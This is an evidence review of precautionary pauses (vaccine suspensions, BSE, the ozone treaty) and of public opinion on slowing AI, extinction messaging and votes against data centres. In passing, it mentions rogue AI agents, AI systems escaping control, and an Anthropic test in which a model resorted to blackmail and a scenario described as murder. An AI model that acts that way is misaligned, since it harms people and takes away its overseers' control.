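| How it ended | Federal agencies resumed use with a warning about clots | The European Medicines Agency found that the benefits outweighed the risks | Officials dropped the vaccine from the national programme |
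| Use afterwards | Open to all adults | Open again, but many countries soon limited it to older people | From May, only for people who asked for it after seeing a doctor |

The American pause badly damaged confidence in the vaccine itself. SurveyMonkey found that 33% of unvaccinated people who were unsure about vaccination would have accepted the vaccine just before the pause, but only 17% would have over the next seven days. In a KFF poll later that month, 46% of adults were at least somewhat confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of its two rivals (CNN, 2021).

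Confidence in the other vaccines also suffered somewhat. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed Americans online and gave them a short account of the clots. Among the unvaccinated, 43% said this made them less willing to take the other vaccines, which use a different technology. The agencies had described a narrow risk, mainly to women under 50, but only 12% of those who knew about the clots knew that most of the patients were women.

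Reactions depended on whether people already trusted the CDC. Among people who did not trust it, 64% said the pause made them less willing to take a different vaccine, compared with 22% of those who did. The pause raised trust in the safety monitoring system for 47% of the people who trusted the CDC and lowered it for 52% of those who didn't. Some of these answers probably came from people who had already decided against vaccination and were expressing that view. Still, the pattern suggests that candour mostly increases trust among people who already trust the institution.

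It is harder to say whether the pause reduced vaccinations overall, because American vaccination rates began to fall at almost the same time. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford study, used weekly figures to estimate what would have happened without the pause and found that it had caused a significant drop. Advisory Board (2021) reported that daily vaccinations fell by more than 30% in a week in Georgia and South Carolina. But they were still rising in California, Kentucky and Utah, even though the pause applied in every state.

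Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) describes a more direct test. Researchers resurveyed 1,143 unvaccinated people they had first surveyed before the pause and found their intentions stable, with a slight shift towards vaccination. In the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, the same team attributed the slowdown to a shortage of people who still wanted a first dose.

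That shortage also distorts surveys of the unvaccinated. Suppose 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are willing and 40 are hesitant. If 30 of the willing people get vaccinated, the hesitant share of the remaining 70 rises from 40% to 57%, though nobody has changed their mind. Salmon and colleagues found that hesitancy among the unvaccinated rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. A damaging pause should have made the rise steeper, so its overall effect was probably small.

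The European evidence supports the same conclusion. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compares changes in uptake between 19 countries that paused the vaccine and nine that did not. The share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that chance could easily explain. A post on Absolutely Maybe, a blog on medical evidence, expresses scepticism about the study's supply data. Vaccines were scarce that spring, so even if some people had left the queue, others would have taken their doses and uptake would not have changed. The study is therefore better evidence that the pauses didn't slow the campaigns than that they did no harm to confidence.

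Surveys found some harm from the suspensions. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen et al., 2022) reports surveys of people in the Netherlands shortly before and after the halt. General willingness to be vaccinated didn't change, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale, and people were much less willing to take the AstraZeneca vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general. According to a study cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, Italians switched to the Pfizer vaccine.

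Denmark's decision, which looks the most extreme, follows from the threshold for precaution. Danish officials faced roughly the same risk of clots as other countries, but Denmark would lose less by giving up the vaccine because infections were low, most of the oldest people were already vaccinated, and other vaccines were arriving. The officials said openly that they might have decided differently in the middle of a severe outbreak. Letting people opt in later also weakened the charge of paternalism. By September, more than 80% of Danes aged 12 and over had received both doses, one of the highest rates in Europe. Jain and Lorgelly left Denmark out of their comparison because it never restarted the vaccine, so nobody knows whether the rate would have been higher if it had. Danes also trusted their health authorities unusually well beforehand.

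### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. In 1989 a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if that assessment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

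The public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk to humans was remote, but it called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. The government had taken precautions, such as banning cattle brains and spinal cords from food in 1989. But the inquiry found that people applied such rules less rigorously because they didn't believe BSE threatened human life. The reassurance had therefore damaged the safety measures as well as public trust.

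The ministry in charge also had two conflicting jobs, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in the United States. Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005) trace how the agriculture ministry came to serve food producers. Lofstedt (2004) considers the number and size of regulatory scandals, including this one, the most important cause of declining public trust in Europe, ahead of broader explanations such as the way the media amplify risk.

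In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, which had no duty to promote farming. Its board met in public, and it published its advice to ministers. In 2002, when it seemed possible that sheep had caught BSE too, the agency told people that the risk was theoretical and that it was not advising them to stop eating lamb. It also brought farmers, butchers and consumer groups together to agree on precautions. Rothstein (2003), in *Precautionary Bans or Sacrificial Lambs?*, reports that the European Commission at first rejected the result, so the agency's openness at home gave it no extra authority with the Commission.

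The agency was also willing to relax a rule that had kept cattle older than thirty months out of Britain's food supply since 1996. It reviewed the evidence in public and in 2003 recommended testing older animals instead, and the government made the change in 2005. This caused little protest, perhaps because the agency had no reason to favour farmers when it said beef was safer.

Trust in the agency is fairly high. In its own surveys, among people who knew something about it, nearly eight in ten trusted it to make sure that food was safe in 2020, and about seven in ten did in 2023. In the autumn of 2000, shortly after the agency opened, a survey by the market researcher Mintel found that 41% of consumers could not be sure that the food they bought was safe, according to Edwards, a food industry consultant. The questions were too different to show how much the agency raised public confidence.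 Its openness did not protect it from criticism on every subject. Brenda Dean, who reviewed the agency in 2005, found that most people she consulted thought it had strayed from the evidence when it spoke about GM and organic food.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but before researchers had established that CFCs caused it.

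The first version of the agreement required fairly little. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* describes a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999. Falkner (2005) calls the agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and says that developments after 1987 transformed it.

The treaty's rules made those later changes much easier. Starting in 1990, members had to reassess the limits at least every four years, after panels of experts reported on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. If members couldn't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covered, and the new limits bound all members without a new treaty. At the 1990 review, members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date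 forward to 1996. In the spring of 1988, experts had expected companies to take at least a decade to make significant changes, according to the Los Angeles Times. If negotiators had needed to set a final limit in 1987, they would probably have relied on such forecasts and set a weak one.

Exemptions kept the CFC phase-out from harming people who had no alternative. After 1996, a country could ask to keep making CFCs for a use that was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no acceptable substitute. Asthma inhalers were the main case, and the exemptions shrank as companies developed CFC-free inhalers. Deciding exemptions use by use answered the charge that delay does harm, without weakening the general rule.

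The treaty also addressed the rivalry charge. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that rich countries paid into. China and India, which had held back, joined soon after the fund was created. Scientists could also check the results, which is rarely possible when a precaution works. They measured the chlorine in the upper atmosphere as it peaked and began to fall. In 2018 they noticed that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then dropped.

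### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if scientists showed that they endangered health. For the next decade it opposed further regulation. In 1986 DuPont explained that there had been time to wait because any damage would be gradual and research would soon settle the question. It also said that measurements had found no persistent change in the world's ozone. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the company stood by its promise but that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had fallen over the heavily populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

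DuPont later told Congress that it had made a voluntary decision based on the science, more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. According to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, the company dropped its research on substitutes once Ronald Reagan's election removed the political pressure, and told Congress as late as 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis".

Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, offer a commercial explanation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont already had promising alternatives. An international phase-out would force every customer to buy new, more expensive chemicals that only a few companies could make. The threat of American regulation mattered too, because rules that applied only at home would have left foreign producers free to undercut DuPont.

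The commercial explanation accounts well for DuPont's preference for a worldwide rule but less well for the timing of its reversal. CFC profits had been weak for years, yet the company reversed itself within three weeks of defending its old position. The scientific report probably prompted the reversal, which DuPont minded less because of its prospects for selling substitutes. In Bruce Yandle's terms the company was a bootlegger, supporting regulation from which it could profit, and the ozone layer benefited anyway. But DuPont also promoted replacement gases that turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to extend the treaty to cover them.

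Commercial interest may also make the Montreal Protocol's design look more powerful than it is. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to profit from the replacement. An industry with nothing else to sell would have resisted a review every four years much more strongly.

### Recurring features and exceptions

In the cases that went well, officials gave their reasons, including the weak ones, and somebody had to re-examine the evidence within a known time. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the AstraZeneca vaccine in about a week, and the ozone treaty required its members to meet. Alternatives were also available or on the way. Americans could have the Pfizer vaccine instead, and manufacturers could switch to other gases. Dieters had no substitute when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin. Alternatives may explain as much of the success as candour does,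 and it isn't possible to separate their effects in these cases.

Denmark doesn't fit the pattern, because it set no end date for its withdrawal and still vaccinated most of its people. The Johnson & Johnson pause was short, narrow and candidly explained, yet it halved demand for the vaccine among undecided people.

Japan's experience with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, contradicts the pattern more seriously. In June 2013, after press reports of girls with chronic pain, the health ministry suspended its recommendation of the vaccine. This was a very mild restriction, since the vaccine stayed free to anyone who asked for it. The ministry called the suspension temporary and set up an expert review. In early 2014 the experts concluded that the vaccine's ingredients were not causing the symptoms, but the ministry was not obliged to act on this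 and did not fully restore the recommendation until 2022.

By then vaccination had fallen from about 70% of eligible girls to less than 1%. In 2020 Kate Simms, Sharon Hanley and colleagues estimated that the drop would eventually cause at least 5,000 extra deaths from cervical cancer among women born between 1994 and 2007.

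## Public support for slowing AI, and who is trusted to do it

Japan's health ministry only stopped recommending a vaccine, but worried families then stopped getting it. Americans are worried about AI, and in autumn 2026 polls most said it was moving too fast. These polls may not amount to a mandate for slowing AI, because support can fall once opponents campaign. California's labelling measure had 61% support before its opponents began to advertise.

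### The autumn polls

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", the other possible answers.

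The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. When given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported more support for slowing than stopping that month.

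On 21 October, the progressive polling group Navigator Research published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did 62% of frequent AI users.

The AP-NORC question asked for an opinion about AI's speed and proposed no action. Navigator's asked about regulation in general. Only Quinnipiac's mentioned a drawback, a slowdown, yet it drew the most support, perhaps because people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't much mind one. A question that mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead would have been a harder test of support.

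The timing may have raised Quinnipiac's figures, since it polled just after warnings about rogue AI agents. Opposition to nuclear power also jumped after Three Mile Island and then eased for a while. But most Americans already wanted caution before September. A Gallup poll in October 2025 found that 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong.

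### When voters hear the other side

Support for California's labelling measure fell by about 12 points between a September poll and the vote, and support for Washington's fell by 17. Falls of that size would reduce Navigator's 66% to 54% or 49%, while Quinnipiac's 86% would remain a majority in either case. The comparison is crude because the No campaign in California could attack the measure's details, and a general phrase like "independent safety standards" has no details to attack.

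Some pollsters have included an argument against slowing AI in the question. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to compare mandatory safety standards with several alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose the standards every time. So the argument that slowing down lets rivals get ahead doesn't win when it is one line in a survey. In a campaign, voters would hear it for weeks and might hear it last, and in Chong and Druckman's experiments the most recent message had the edge.

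CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on a survey that showed respondents arguments for and against 79 economic policies, including taxes on AI and a national wealth fund. CSAIP concluded that some policies big enough for the problem would struggle to win public support. The survey's policies were not safety rules, but the results show that worry about AI does not guarantee support for every strong remedy.

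People's opinions on AI may also be easy to change because few people rank it among their main concerns. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The result is more believable because Alex Bores's new organisation, which commissioned the poll, would surely have liked a higher ranking. In Navigator's October survey, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, accepts that large majorities want more care but argues that AI isn't yet extremely important to them.

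Party loyalty could change public opinion on AI faster than advertising could. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of partisan polarisation on AI striking and said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. President Trump has opposed slowing AI because of China, but 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was moving too fast. Experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus suggest that if the parties move far apart, many of those Republicans will follow their party even when it has the weaker argument.

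### Whom people trust to decide

People who want AI slowed down mostly don't want politicians or AI companies in charge. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they would trust most to regulate AI.

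| Choice | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the FDA | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

The wording probably affects this ranking. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superhuman AI, asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations were among the top three choices, ahead of technology companies. Many Americans like the word "scientific" more than "United Nations", though the two surveys also asked different questions.

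The phrase "independent experts" also has the advantage that respondents can imagine whichever experts they like. Real experts have employers and friends, as METR's critics pointed out. The group people trust most, experts outside government, has no authority to stop a company from releasing a model and would need a law to get it. Britain dealt with this problem in embryo research by giving legal powers to a body on which doctors and researchers were a minority. An American version would need an act of Congress, and the public doesn't much trust either party on AI.

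### The British trial of 3,467 adults

Supporting a rule in a survey is easy, and politicians pay more attention to people who write letters or turn up at meetings. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to find out which AI harms would move people to do such things. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and a plan it had registered in advance. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives four of the scores on the resulting index:

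| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The researchers appear to have scaled the results against the strongest harm, since the top score is exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Suppose reading about the environment raised willingness to act by half a point on a seven-point scale and reading about extinction raised it by 0.07. The index would show 100 and 14, although neither effect was large.

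Harms with similar scores may also be ranked in the wrong order. Social Change Lab planned experiments with eight conditions, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could produce a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between two groups.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also readier to act when the harm was happening now and when it fell on others they felt responsible for. This helps explain the order, because people can be angry today at a company that drains a town's reservoir, but nobody is yet to blame for an accident with a machine that hasn't been built. The researchers did not induce the anger, so some people may have felt angrier because they already wanted to act.

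Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, propose three other reasons extinction is a weak message: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine very rapid change, and a story in which everybody dies leaves nobody to rescue. Their own message test, with 1,063 respondents, also ranked extinction last, but unlike the other study it ranked jobs and children first.

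People can also sincerely see AI as a threat without being willing to act on it. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is stronger evidence of support than a stated intention, but the figure includes all participants, whatever they had read, so it doesn't show that any one message produced the signatures. Warnings about extinction may work better on legislators than on the public. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to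 publicly support AI safety measures.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who saw news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of present harms or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* stresses another finding, that participants worried more about job loss, bias and disinformation than about catastrophe throughout the experiments.

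This is good evidence against the idea that fearing one danger more makes people worry less about others. The same may not hold for newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A committee that uses its only hearing of the year on superintelligence, for example, has none left for biased hiring software.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The measures were spread over ten states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

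Towns that hold such votes are likely to be ones where people are already angry, so the results slightly exaggerate the national mood. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* cites a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, in which 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. By mid-2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against projects.

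Campaigns about extinction have a much smaller following. A march through London in February, which PauseAI organised with a new group called Pull the Plug, drew about 300 people and was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts it with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching, but extinction campaigns also trail in votes and local groups.

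| | Opposition to data centres | Campaigns against extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Residents | Researchers, non-profits and video creators, some of them paid |
| The harm | Higher bills, less water and noise, soon or already | Loss of control over future systems |
| Who pays for stopping | The developer, and a town that gives up jobs and taxes | AI companies, and anyone who would gain from faster progress |
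| Who decides | Local voters or their council | Congress, or several governments together |
| Charge of obstruction | Easy to make, but the developer can build elsewhere | Strong, because a general halt also delays medicines |
| Charge of hidden motives | Hard to make stick | Easier, because of who funds the campaigns |

The objection that restraint helps a rival mostly does not apply to the local votes. If one town refuses a data centre and the next county accepts it, most of the noise goes to the next county, so the refusal still protects the town. In the earlier formula, *r*, the chance that the harm arrives anyway, stays close to zero. Electricity is a partial exception because neighbouring places often share a grid. For extinction, *r* could be high because a system that escapes control in another country could harm everyone.

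The vote also answers much of the paternalism charge, because the people restricting the project are those who would live beside it and who give up some of its economic benefits. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and well-paid careers in return for a $165 billion project. Residents who vote no after reading such a flyer at least know what they were promised.

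It is difficult to accuse a woman of hidden motives when she says she doesn't want her electricity bill to rise, because she is open about her self-interest. Campaigners who warn of human extinction are easier to accuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how non-profits pay for online videos about the danger, including one that planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Wealthy technology donors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause. Super PACs backed by Meta and OpenAI call the campaigners "doomers" and say the rules they want would favour Anthropic.

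Some of the campaigners' methods also make it easier to accuse them of raising false alarms. One video maker told his audience that a film about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The murder detail came from the company's paper, but a viewer who later learned that the "murder" took place in a test might trust the next warning less.

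### Bills and water

The November results may also have little to do with AI safety. In Quinnipiac's March poll, most opponents of a local data centre cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as reasons. Many would presumably object to a large factory for the same reasons. A developer that built its own power station and recycled its water would meet both objections, and could then train any model it liked. A project that one town rejects can also go to another, so local refusals may relocate AI development more than they slow it.

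The evidence supports most of this reading. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which proposes building on the local campaigns, says that none of them is protesting against AI in the abstract. But residents can support safety rules without fearing extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres.

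Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests that campaigns about nearby harms could lead to wider rules. Its main precedent is the UK's Online Safety Act, which public anger helped to produce after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The Act covers far more than her case. The essay also cites the climate movement, which tied traffic pollution to long-term warming. The British precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Act gave a national regulator power over the companies concerned, and ministers could then extend that power. A vote against a data centre gives a town control over a piece of land, so its council can refuse a building permit but has no right to inspect a model.

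Campaigners who try to join the two causes could also damage the local one. An industry lobbyist could quote the essay's line "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones" at a town meeting, and a resident who had come about her water bill would then have to explain that she wasn't working for somebody else.
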